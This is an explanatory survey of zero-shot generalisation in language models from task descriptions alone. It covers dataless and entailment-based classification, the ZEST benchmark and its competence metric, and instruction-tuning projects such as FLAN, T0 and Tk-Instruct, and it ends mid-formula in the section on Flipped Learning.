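# Zero-shot generalisation from task descriptions: unseen labels, relations and output structures

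## What does it mean to do a task from its description alone?

A language model does a task from its description alone when it has seen no labelled examples of that task, either in training or in the prompt. Researchers call this zero-shot. It is useful because most tasks people want done with text have no training data. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone planning a camping trip who wants the name and location of every campground mentioned in a collection of documents. No dataset exists for that request, and labelling thousands of passages to train a system would take longer than reading the documents. The camper could instead describe the request to a model in one sentence.

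Even this small request contains several things that a model may never have had to find before. "Campground" and "location" are entity types, or kinds of thing to find in text. The link between a campground and its location is a relation type. If the camper instead wanted the passages sorted into "closure notice" and "general information", those two categories would be labels. A label has a name, which the model must output, and may also have a definition of what belongs in the category. The camper may want the results as records, each with one field for the campground and one for its location. A schema formally describes such fields, their types and their nesting. Models often write the records in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

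### A task and its description

Weller and colleagues define a task as a set of allowed inputs *X*, a set of allowed outputs *Y*, and a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) over input-output pairs. The distribution is the product of *p*(*x*), which is how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the rule that links an input to its right output. For the camper, *X* is passages from the documents, *Y* is every possible list of campgrounds with locations, and the rule links each passage to the list it supports. *Y* also needs a "not applicable" answer, since some passages will be about something else.

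The task description is the text that conveys *Y* and the rule. It must apply to any input of the right kind, unlike an ordinary question about one passage, such as which campground a particular ranger recommended.

In conventional supervised learning, the people who build a dataset write a description of the task, annotators use it to label a few thousand inputs, and the builders train a model on the labelled pairs without the description. The model has to infer the rule from the pairs, and it can also learn patterns that are accidents of the sample. Weller and colleagues object that this discards the text that was enough for a human to do the task. They instead give the model the description together with the input, train it on many tasks in this form, and then give it a description of a task that was not among them.

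Without examples, the description alone has to specify the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, point out that a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" is unclear even to a person, who cannot tell which columns to include or how to lay them out. One worked example would show both. Some failures on described tasks are therefore due to an unclear description rather than the model's limitations, and a low score alone does not distinguish the two.

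### Precision, recall and F1

Most studies of the subject report some form of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 equals 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which stays close to the lower of *P* and *R*, so a model cannot get a high F1 by naming everything or by naming only the one case with its highest confidence.

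Suppose the camper has 100 passages, of which 10 are closure notices and 90 are general information, and a model sorts them like this:

| Label | Passages with this label | Times the model chose it | Right choices | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closure notice | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| general information | 90 | 92 | 88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the last column, 0.82. Accuracy, the share of all passages sorted correctly, is 94%. A model that ignored the rare label and answered "general information" every time would still reach 90% accuracy, but its F1 on closure notices would be zero and its macro-F1 would fall to 0.47. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of zero-shot text classification, uses macro-F1 because it gives each label the same weight, however rare the label is.

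### From label names to prompts

The idea that a category's name might replace training data is older than large language models. In *Importance of Semantic Representation*, Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008) observed that text classifiers treated labels as arbitrary identifiers, although a person can sort posts into "baseball" and "politics" without training because the names mean something. Their method, dataless classification, turns both the document and the label name into vectors with one dimension for each Wikipedia article. Each word adds weight to the dimensions of the articles that contain it. The classifier picks the label whose vector is nearest to the document's.

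On ten two-way choices between internet newsgroups, this method reached 85.29% accuracy with no labelled data. A conventional classifier trained on ten labelled examples reached 71.71%, and one trained on a hundred reached 92.41%. Matching on shared words alone gave 65.73%, so most of the benefit came from the information Wikipedia adds to the newsgroup's name. Chang and colleagues helped the method by rewriting the newsgroup names by hand, expanding "mac" to "macintosh apple", for example. Most of the pairs were also easier to tell apart because they covered very different subjects, such as motorcycles and Microsoft Windows.

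They also worked out why distance matters. Suppose each category has an ideal vector, and every document is closer to its own category's ideal than to any other by at least a margin γ. The label name approximates that ideal with an error of less than η. By the triangle inequality, replacing the ideals with the names reduces the margin by at most 2η, so the classifier still chooses correctly as long as η is no more than half of γ. A rough name is therefore enough when categories are far apart, but may not be when they are close. The newsgroups on Christianity and on religion in general were a hard pair. In the labelled data, the words that best distinguished them included "nntp", a term from the newsgroup software, and "rutgers". No encyclopaedia links those words to either topic. A model that has only the label names cannot find a boundary that those names do not convey.

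Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, replaced the comparison of vectors with a judgement about sentences. Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Large datasets for it already existed, and a model trained on them can classify text into categories it has no examples of. Take a fragment from their emotion data, "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", with the candidate labels joy, anger and fear. The method runs as follows:

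1. The fragment becomes the premise.
2. A template turns each label into a hypothesis: "this text expresses joy", "this text expresses anger", "this text expresses fear".
3. The entailment model scores each hypothesis against the premise. Say, for illustration, that the scores are 0.02, 0.31 and 0.58.
4. The best supported hypothesis wins, and the answer is fear, which is also the annotators' label.

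Nothing in the fragment resembles the word "fear", so a method that compares word meanings has little evidence for that label. If a text can have several labels, it gets every label whose hypothesis the model judges to be entailed. Adding a label requires one more sentence and no training.

Yin and colleagues tested this with BERT-base, a small language model of the period, on three kinds of label. With no labelled data for any of them, a combination of three entailment models scored 45.7% accuracy on topics, against 28.6% for the Wikipedia method of 2008. The label-weighted F1 was 25.2 against 8.0 on emotions, and 38.0 against 26.0 on needs in a disaster, such as shelter or water. The gains are large, though the score on emotions was still low. The models did worse when the hypotheses contained the label's dictionary definition instead of its name, with topic accuracy falling from 48.4%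 to 26.0%. The definitions came straight from WordNet, a lexical database, and made clumsy sentences, so their wording may explain as much of the drop as the model does.

Entailment still needs a model trained to make one particular kind of judgement. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed removing this requirement in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. A system for a single task estimates *p*(output | input), but a general one must also condition on the task, so it estimates *p*(output | input, task). Since words can express the task, the task, input and output can all fit into one stretch of text. Web pages already contain such text, for instance where a writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model, trained only to predict the next word, would learn these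 tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave some support to this. When "TL;DR:" was appended to a news article, the model wrote something like a summary. Without that prompt, its average score for overlap with human summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so the words did affect its output. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and GPT-2's developers described its zero-shot performance as far from usable in practice. They also used "zero-shot" more loosely than this report does, since their translation prompts included pairs of English and French sentences.

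A year later, Brown and colleagues clarified the terms in their work on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They sorted their tests by the number of worked examples in the prompt and reserved "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 had reached an F1 of 55. GPT-3 reached 81.5 zero-shot and 85.0 with several examples. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the corresponding accuracies were 64.3% and 71.2%. Examples still improved the results, but the model no longer needed them to give a sensible answer. Later models added instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each paired with a written instruction.

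The older methods are still in use. Aarab compared 38 models on 22 English datasets, with every label written out as a short description. The best entailment model reached a macro-F1 of 0.60, and Mistral-Nemo, an instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.67. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model built to rank search results by relevance, scored highest at 0.72. It treats the text as a query and the label descriptions as the documents to rank, which is similar to what Chang and colleagues did with Wikipedia. The comparison stops at 12 billion parameters because Aarab was interested in models that are cheap and fast to run, so it doesn't cover today's largest models.

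### What can still be new to a modern model

"Zero-shot" changed its meaning over these years, and four different claims now share the word.

The oldest form of zero-shot generalisation involves unseen labels. For example, a model that has learned to sort news into "sports" and "health" must now also use "politics". Yin and colleagues separate this case from a stricter one, in which the model has had no labelled data for any of the categories. Even the milder version was hard for BERT-base. After training on five topics, it scored 72.6% on texts about those topics and 44.3% on texts about five others. Training it on entailment before training it on the topics raised the second figure to 52.1% and lowered the first by less than two points.

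Weller and colleagues use zero-shot in a broader sense, in which the whole task is new and the description is of the task rather than of one extra label. Their benchmark, ZEST, is made up of such tasks. Some also require a new output structure, such as a list of waterfall hikes in a park, each marked yes or no for wheelchair access. In the remaining sense, from GPT-3, zero-shot means a prompt without examples.

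That last condition is easy to meet with any model, because it concerns only the prompt. The model may still have seen the task in training, and Brown and colleagues said explicitly that their terms do not settle whether a model learns a task on the spot or recognises it. "Zero-shot" can also cause confusion when a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) calls this zero-shot transfer, and reserves "zero-shot generalization" for tasks or domains the model has not encountered at all.

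It is hard to tell whether a task is new in that fuller sense to a model trained on much of the web. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) compared how models performed on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. They tested twelve models, from the GPT-3 series to open models such as LLaMA and Vicuna, on sixteen classification datasets. On the older datasets, the models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. They rarely beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin on classification tasks with no sign of leaked examples.

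Harder new datasets could produce the same pattern, but conventionally trained models did no worse on the recent ones. Direct evidence was more mixed. Alpaca's fine-tuning data contained eight examples of one sentiment task, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But it also beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples. The study makes a good case that some early "zero-shot" scores were inflated, but does not show by how much. All twelve models date from 2023 or earlier, so their poor results on uncontaminated tasks cannot be used to judge current systems. It is still hard to know what a model has seen. Aarab (2026) avoided models whose documented training tasks included the test datasets, but could not rule out undocumented overlap.

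A label usually counts as unseen if it does not occur in the task-specific training data, even though a label such as "politics" or "protein" will have occurred many times in pretraining text. This exposure probably helps. For models that match images with text, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that accuracy on a concept rose with its frequency in the pretraining data, and was significantly lower for concepts that never occurred there. A label is new relative to pretraining as well only if someone has invented its name or given a familiar name a new definition.

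Output structures are the easiest of the four to make new. A thousand common field names yield more than eight trillion different sets of five, before any nesting, so a particular schema is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, even if that data included every field name in the schema and a great deal of JSON. The model can then get the arrangement of the fields only from the request.

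## How was this ability first tested systematically?

The earliest zero-shot studies each tested a model on one task with one kind of novelty, such as topic labels or relation types held out of training. Weller and colleagues wanted a test in which the same model had to classify text, extract information and fill in structured records, with only the task description to indicate which. Their ZEST benchmark has 1,251 task descriptions in English, each paired with about 20 passages. Many of the descriptions are versions of others altered in set ways, so researchers can see which kinds of change cause a model to fail.

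### Building the tasks

Every task description in ZEST is a question, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" Weller and colleagues chose questions because researchers had plenty of experience collecting answers to them from crowdworkers, and because a model might benefit from earlier training on question answering. The question "What are the hikes in this national park?" could also be written as an instruction to list the hikes in a park. Both are task descriptions because they apply to any park.

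Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote questions that someone might ask about any US president, dog breed or national park. They wrote them before anyone had gathered the passages, so they could not borrow the passages' wording. After Weller and colleagues removed duplicates, about 100 questions remained for each of the three domains. Half of these went into the test set, 40% into the training set and 10% into the development set, which researchers use to choose settings before the final test. Other workers then wrote altered versions of the questions. Each version stayed in the same set as its original, so a model could not train on a question and then be tested on a rewording of it. The final sets have 538 tasks for training, 114 for development and 599 for testing.

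The passages came from Google and Bing searches of a few websites, mainly Wikipedia and the National Park Service's pages, and average about 122 words. Three workers answered each question for each passage. For yes-or-no questions, Weller and colleagues used the majority answer. For extraction questions, they used the answer that the others contained, which favoured shorter answers.

A search for a question's keywords returns many passages that mention the subject without answering the question. The right answer for these is "not applicable" (NA), which makes up 62% of the answers in the test set, so a model that never answers NA will be wrong most of the time.

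About 45% of ZEST's tasks are classification, but their only labels are yes, no and NA, so ZEST does not test whether a model can use a label name it has never had to output. In these tasks, the condition in the question is new, such as whether a park has a waterfall that hikers can reach. The extraction tasks do involve new entity and relation types.

### Five kinds of description

ZEST has five conditions. Weller and colleagues illustrate them with these examples, which all concern "this national park":

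| Condition | Question, shortened | What the passage says | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Can I hike to a waterfall? | Whiskeytown has four major waterfalls | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Is there a waterfall to hike to? | The same passage | Yes |
| Semantic flip | Can I hike to a canyon? | A trail winds along between canyon walls | Yes |
| Composition | What time of year is best for seeing the popular waterfalls? | Two platforms have the best view of Great Falls | NA |
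| Output structure | What waterfall hikes are there and are they wheelchair accessible? | The trail at Bridalveil Fall is paved but too steep for wheelchairs | waterfall hike: Bridalveil Fall; wheelchair accessible: No |

A base task is a question as originally written. A paraphrase rewords the question without changing the task, so the answers should stay the same. For a semantic flip, workers changed as little of the question as they could, often a single word, to make it ask for something else. The answer for any one passage may still be the same, as it is here. Testing on all 20 passages exposes a model that misses the change, because if it still answers about waterfalls, it will be wrong on passages that mention only canyons.

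For composition, each worker saw three random questions from the same set and merged two of them. The example draws on a question about a park's popular tourist spots. The merged question still has one answer, a time of year, so the model does not have to report on two tasks at once. By contrast, output-structure tasks require several answers together, given as a list of JSON records with fields for the requested information. Researchers have since built separate tests for each of these changes.

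### Scoring whole tasks

A person with a new task wants to know whether a model will do that task well. An average over thousands of single answers gives little indication of this, because the right answers may be spread thinly over every task or concentrated in a few. Weller and colleagues therefore score each task separately and count how many tasks reach a threshold. They call the result competence at *T*, or C@*T*. For *M* tasks, where task *j* has the score *μⱼ*,

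C@*T* = (1/*M*) Σ*ⱼ* 1[*μⱼ* ≥ *T*]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the model's score on the task reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If a model scores 95, 80 and 50 on three tasks, its average is 75, its C@75 is two thirds and its C@90 is one third. Raising the 80 to 89 would improve the average but not C@90.

The score for each task is a form of F1 in which NA counts as no answer. Each answer receives a credit between 0 and 1 for its overlap with the correct one. Precision is the sum of these credits, *S*, divided by *m*, the number of passages for which the model gave an answer. Recall is *S* divided by *g*, the number of passages that have an answer. F1 is therefore 2*S* / (*m* + *g*).

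On so few passages, 90 is a severe threshold. For example, a task might have 20 passages, of which eight have an answer, about the average for ZEST. A model that gets all eight right but also answers one passage that should be NA has an F1 of 16/17, or 94%. With two such mistakes, its F1 is 16/18, or 89%, and it fails. One wrong answer to an answerable passage is enough on its own to fail, since it lowers the F1 to 14/16, or 87.5%. C@90 on ZEST therefore roughly counts the tasks that a model does almost without error.

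A model gets credit for a paraphrase or semantic flip only if it reaches the threshold on both the altered task and the base task it came from. This requirement comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Gardner and colleagues made small edits to items from existing test sets, usually changing the right answer. One edit turns "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" into "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. A model is consistent only if it gets the original item and all its edited versions right. This catches models that have learned a shortcut, such as associating a word with an answer, because the shortcut gives the same result before and after the edit. The models they tested did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals. They warn that although these tests can reveal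 a failure, passing them does not confirm that a model has the right rule, since nobody can write every possible edit.

ZEST applies the idea to the task description instead of the input. This makes its scores harder to compare, because a paired task has two chances to fail and a base task has one.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how much a paired score depends on accuracy on single items. If a test has *n* pairs and a model gets *a* of the 2*n* items right, the number of fully correct pairs is at most *a*/2, rounded down, and at least *a* − *n* or zero, whichever is larger. With 100 pairs and 130 right items, anything from 30 to 65 pairs could be correct, depending on how many errors fall in the same pair. They propose comparing a model's paired score with those from all the possible ways of getting the same number of items right.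 A model with 65% accuracy and 45% of pairs correct does at least as well as 93% of these possibilities, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% of pairs correct does at least as well as only 37%. The first model is therefore more consistent for its level of accuracy, although the second scores higher on both measures.

### The results for T5 and BART

Weller and colleagues trained two text-to-text models on the ZEST training tasks: Google's T5-11B, with 11 billion parameters, and Facebook's BART-large, with 406 million. The best version of T5 was also trained on four existing question-answering datasets. Neither model had seen the test tasks, so the test was zero-shot in that sense. The subject matter was not new, however, because both models had been trained on other questions about presidents, dogs and parks, in all five conditions.

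The table gives the test results for the best version of T5 and an estimate of human performance. The mean is an F1 over all answers, regardless of task.

| Condition | T5-11B mean | T5-11B C@75 | T5-11B C@90 | Human mean | Human C@90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 43 | 22 | 88 | 54 |
| Paraphrase | 56 | 32 | 16 | 85 | 50 |
| Semantic flip | 47 | 18 | 5 | 68 | 40 |
| Composition | 65 | 41 | 15 | 79 | 44 |
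| Output structure | 47 | 10 | 3 | 51 | 20 |
| All tasks | 56 | 28 | 12 | 74 | 42 |

T5 received more than half of the available credit but met the 90% standard on only about one task in eight. BART-large had a mean of 38 and a C@90 of 4. The additional question-answering data made almost no difference to T5, whose C@90 was 11 without it.

Composition was no harder than the base tasks by mean score, and about as hard by C@75. Only C@90 was clearly lower, at 15 compared with 22 for the base tasks. The C@90 gap was only two points for the version of T5 without the additional data, and on the development set both versions did better on composition than on the base tasks. These results do not fit Weller and colleagues' description of performance falling steadily from the base tasks to output structure. One likely reason is that many merged questions, like the one about waterfalls, are ordinary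 questions with an extra qualification. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether T5 could carry out two tasks together.

The paraphrase and flip scores need the adjustment that Johnson and Marasović recommend. If T5 passes 22% of base tasks and its results on the two versions of a task are independent, it would pass both versions in about 5% of pairs. If it always passed both or neither, it would pass both in 22% of pairs. The paraphrase score of 16% is much closer to 22%, so T5 still passed most of the tasks it could do when they were reworded. The flip score of 5% matches what independence predicts.

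This estimate assumes that an altered question is as hard as its original, which is doubtful for the flips. The paired rule does not affect their mean score, yet it was also well below that of the base tasks, and the human found them harder too. Weller and colleagues published no C@90 for the altered questions alone, so the low flip score could come from T5 ignoring a changed word or from the flipped questions being difficult in themselves.

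### What the models got wrong

Weller and colleagues sorted 100 errors by type. In 67 of them, the model misjudged whether the passage answered the question. In 37 of these, it gave an answer when the correct response was NA. For example, one passage defined dormant and extinct volcanoes in general terms, and the model concluded that the volcanoes in the park were dormant. In the other 30, the model responded NA although the passage contained an answer. In one case, it failed to recognise an M.A. from Harvard as a graduate degree.

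Nine errors were incomplete lists, such as naming brown trout but not brook trout. The remaining 24 included failures of reasoning and wrong field names in JSON. In the published example of a reasoning failure, the task was to say whether the American Kennel Club had accepted a breed in the last twenty years, and the passage gave the date as 1995. T5 answered no, but the benchmark's answer is yes. T5 seems to have been correct, because the study appeared in 2020, 25 years after the breed was accepted.

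T5 usually got the form of its answers right but often got the contents wrong. Only 1.5% of its responses to output-structure questions were invalid JSON, and it almost never produced JSON when the question did not call for it. Yet it reached the 90% standard on only 3% of these tasks. T5 had seen JSON answers throughout its training on ZEST, so the low rate of invalid JSON shows that it could reuse a familiar format with new field names, but not that it could produce a format it knew only from a description.

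### How much weight the scores can bear

The human scores come from one of the study's authors, who labelled 55 of the 599 test tasks. With so small a sample, the human C@90 of 42 has a usual 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. T5's score of 12 is well outside that range, so the overall gap is probably real. The human scores for single conditions are based on about 11 tasks each on average, so different results on two or three tasks would change them considerably.

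It is also odd that someone who helped to design the benchmark met the standard on fewer than half of its tasks. The strict threshold explains part of this, and errors in the answer key may explain more. The task descriptions may also contribute, since they average 12 words and leave many borderline cases open. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) describes them as short and question-like. It uses the full instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers, in which the task definition alone averages about 66 tokens (words or pieces of words) and separate sections cover things to avoid. People who followed these instructions reached over 96% accuracy on a sample of 240 items. The two human scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the instructions included worked examples.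 But the difference suggests that a ZEST score partly measures how well a model guesses what the question's writer meant.

Weller and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained T5 on the questions without the passages. On the development set, this version reached a C@90 of 7, against 12 for T5 with both, or about 8 tasks against 14. A model that sees only the question must give the same answer for every passage. By the F1 formula, it can reach 90% only if at least 17 of the 20 passages share one answer, or if all of them are NA. As many as eight of T5's 14 successes may therefore have been on such tasks, which can be solved without reading the passages.

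This affects the other measures much less. Without the passages, the mean score fell from 56 to 12 and C@75 from 32 to 10, so T5 was generally using the text. C@90 is more affected because it counts only the tasks on which a model does best, and these include the tasks with predictable answers. Weller and colleagues did not report the same check for the test set.

Small differences in C@90 also mean little. Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, trained BART-large seven times with different random starting points. Its C@90 on the development set averaged 7.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7, or about two tasks. Their method, Hypter, raised BART-large's test score from 3.98 to 4.43, or about three tasks out of 599. Development-set scores for single conditions are even less stable. On output structure, BART-large had a C@90 of 20 on the development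 set and 2 on the test set.

All of these results date from 2020 and 2021. The public leaderboard where Weller, Lourie and colleagues collect results had four entries in November 2025, the latest from December 2020, and nobody appears to have published a run of ZEST on a model released after 2021. The C@90 of 12 therefore describes one fine-tuned model from that period and can't be used to judge the limits of current systems. At the time, Weller and colleagues thought no model was close to being able to read descriptions of the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and do well without further training. A new run on ZEST would still be informative, because the leaderboard scores models against test answers that its creators kept hidden.

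## How do models learn to follow descriptions of new tasks?

Weller and colleagues trained T5 and BART on hundreds of tasks with descriptions, then tested them on new ones. GPT-3 could follow some instructions without such training, so part of the ability must come from pretraining. Instruction tuning then strengthens this ability.

### What next-token prediction teaches

During pretraining, a model reads a long text *x*₁, *x*₂, … and adjusts its weights to reduce

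−Σ*ₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

This is the total penalty for giving a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The formula has no term for tasks, but Radford and colleagues speculated that a model can reduce the penalty by learning the tasks that web text happens to contain.

The model also has to learn which task comes next. A passage could continue in many ways, and the words just before the continuation indicate which one is coming. For example, "In short" usually comes before a summary, so the model learns to use such phrases to predict what follows. When a user later writes a task description that gives a similar cue, the model continues with something like the result of that task.

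Some of this training is hardly implicit. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the data someone would collect to train a trivia model. They suspect that pages like these account for much of the zero-shot ability of models such as GPT-3.

A model trained only in this way is unreliable when the description doesn't resemble anything common on the web. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that this is one reason GPT-3 did much worse on reading comprehension and entailment without examples than with them. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten wordings of a two-way entailment task, where guessing scores about 50%. It scored 58.8% with one wording and a median of 53% with the other nine.

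### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains the model directly on descriptions followed by results. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect existing labelled datasets and sort them into families, such as translation, sentiment and entailment.
2. Write several instructions for each dataset, with slots for the input. One of the T0 templates for entailment asks "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and takes yes, maybe or no as the answer.
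3. Set aside whole families for testing.
4. Mix the remaining datasets together and train the pretrained model to produce the right answer to each instruction and input.
5. Give the model instructions for the families it has not trained on.

Holding out one dataset would not be enough, because a model could learn entailment from another entailment dataset. Wei and colleagues also removed paraphrase datasets from training when they tested on entailment, because the two tasks are similar. They acknowledge that sorting tasks into families is partly subjective.

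Three projects from 2021 and 2022 established the method. Wei and colleagues at Google built FLAN, and Sanh and colleagues built T0 with volunteers from 24 institutions. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors for *Super-NaturalInstructions* and used them to train Tk-Instruct.

| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters | T5, 11 billion | T5, 11 billion |
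| Training data | 62 datasets in 12 families, minus those held out | 39 datasets in 8 families | 757 English tasks |
| Instructions | 10 short templates per dataset | 8 templates per dataset on average | 1 definition per task, about 57 words on average |
| Held out | One family at a time, with a new model for each | Entailment, coreference, sentence completion and word senses | 119 English tasks from categories not used in training |
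| Prompt in the main test | Instruction only | Instruction only | Definition and two worked examples |

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use whichever of FLAN's templates did best on a development set, so labelled examples helped to choose the wording. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median over all their wordings. Their model, T0, still matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

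Both models did poorly on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. FLAN improved on its untuned starting model in only three of seven such tests. Wei and colleagues think instructions are largely redundant for these tasks because the model already works by continuing text. T0's results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, fit this explanation. Its median accuracy rose from 34% to 58% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction.

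Wang and colleagues scored Tk-Instruct by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference. It reached 62.0, compared with 52.1 for OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT and 74.3 for a T5 model trained on labelled data for the test tasks. The first two models had two examples in the prompt and the third had trained on the tasks, so none of these scores is strictly zero-shot. A 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct scored 45.0 when trained and tested with definitions alone, and 54.3 with two examples added.

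### How tasks, model size and wording affect the result

Training on more kinds of task helped in all three projects. FLAN's average score on held-out families generally rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of training families from one to seven, and it had not levelled off at seven, although adding the sentiment family made almost no difference. Tk-Instruct's score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to all 757. By contrast, using more than 64 examples per task did not improve its score.

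The findings on model size conflict. Instruction tuning improved Google's models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. However, T0 improved on its starting model even at 3 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct far outscored an untuned T5 with 11 billion, so at least some small models can benefit. Sanh and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining and their own more varied prompts may explain the conflict. Task variety can also partly make up for size. T5-large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the larger T5-3B trained on 128 tasks.

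The instructions themselves also matter. Wei and colleagues trained one version of FLAN on inputs and outputs alone, and another with only the dataset's name in front of each input. Both did substantially worse on held-out tasks than the version trained with instructions. The first comparison is weak because that version was trained without instructions but tested with them. The second is fairer because they tested that version with dataset names as well as with instructions.

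Wang and colleagues also found that practice with examples did not carry over to task definitions. When they tested 3-billion-parameter models with definitions alone, the model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while a model trained on pairs of examples without definitions scored only 22.4.

Using several wordings for each dataset made little difference to FLAN, but going from one wording to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of 11 datasets. The T0 wordings were longer and more inventive, which may explain the difference. In one, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

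### Varied instructions, checkable rewards and reasoning

Models fine-tuned with an instruction that never varies can fail when its wording changes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two puzzles. One was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and the training prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the moves were renamed, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Success with the new names rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero.

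To find out why, Lin and colleagues changed the test so that the prompt still had instructions to answer in numbers, but the game accepted only the original words. The models did nearly as well as on the training puzzle. They could still solve the puzzle, but they were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training.

The remedy was to name the four moves with random words in each training example and state in the prompt what each word meant. Success with unfamiliar names then improved greatly, and success in the fake version fell sharply, as expected if the models were using the instructions. Researchers have also applied this idea to label names by randomising them.

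Other recent work also favours variety, though less directly. *ArgInstruct* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to analyse arguments. Training on the specialised tasks alone gave the best results on new examples of those tasks, but a mixture of specialised, machine-generated and general instructions ranked best on argumentation tasks the model had not trained on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that small transformers switch from memorising their training tasks to using a general rule as the tasks become more varied. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that varied training tasks helped GPT-2 with inputs outside the training range. The models in the last two studies learned artificial tasks from examples, so the results may not carry over to written descriptions.

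Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model on many tasks. The model tries an answer, a program checks it and gives it a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. *Forge* (2026) applied this to optimisation problems. With the same total amount of data, training on ten kinds of problem gave an average score of 53.6 on unrelated benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for three kinds. This 0.6-point gap is small, though the paper presents it as strong evidence for diversity. Changing only the training schedule moved the same average by 0.2 points.

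Instruction-following scores rose by 6.1% over the baseline when training covered all the problems, possibly because each problem states constraints and a solution that breaks them receives little reward. But these constraints are rules of optimisation problems rather than requests for a certain length or format, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of rewarding a model for following a description.

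Training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers helped in a different way from varied instructions. Models that Lin and colleagues trained this way coped much better with harder puzzles, such as larger Sokoban grids or arithmetic with five cards instead of four. Combining reasoning with varied prompts helped with both new instructions and harder puzzles, and matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, so this was not an independent comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning.

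### Predicting the instruction from the label

Instruction tuning can also bias a model towards particular answers. In *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022) noticed that tests of T0 on new tasks mostly used labels it had often produced in training, such as "yes" and "no". When "maybe" was also an option, T0 still favoured "yes" and "no".

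Their method, Flipped Learning, has the model read each label instead of writing it. Let *I* be the instruction, *x* the input and *l* a candidate label. The usual method picks the label with the highest *P*(*l* | *I*, *x*). By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*l* | *I*, *x*) = *P*(*I* | *x*, *l*) *P*(*l* | *x*) / *P*(*I* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every label. If all labels are also equally likely before the model sees the instruction, *P*(*l* | *x*) is constant too, and the best label is the one with the highest *P*(*I* | *x*, *l*). In the camper's case, the model would read a passage with the label "closure notice" and score how well they predict the instruction to sort passages into closure notices and general information. It would then do the same with "general information" and choose the label with the higher score.

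Ordinary training is not enough for this to work. Every passage in a dataset comes with the same kind of instruction, so a model can predict the instruction without checking whether the label fits. Ye and colleagues therefore added an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving a high probability to the instruction when the label is wrong:

*L* = −Σ*ₜ* log *P*(*Iₜ* | *x*, *l*_right, *I*₍<*ₜ*₎) − λ Σ*ₜ* log(1 − *P*(*Iₜ* | *x*, *l*_wrong, *I*₍<*ₜ*₎))

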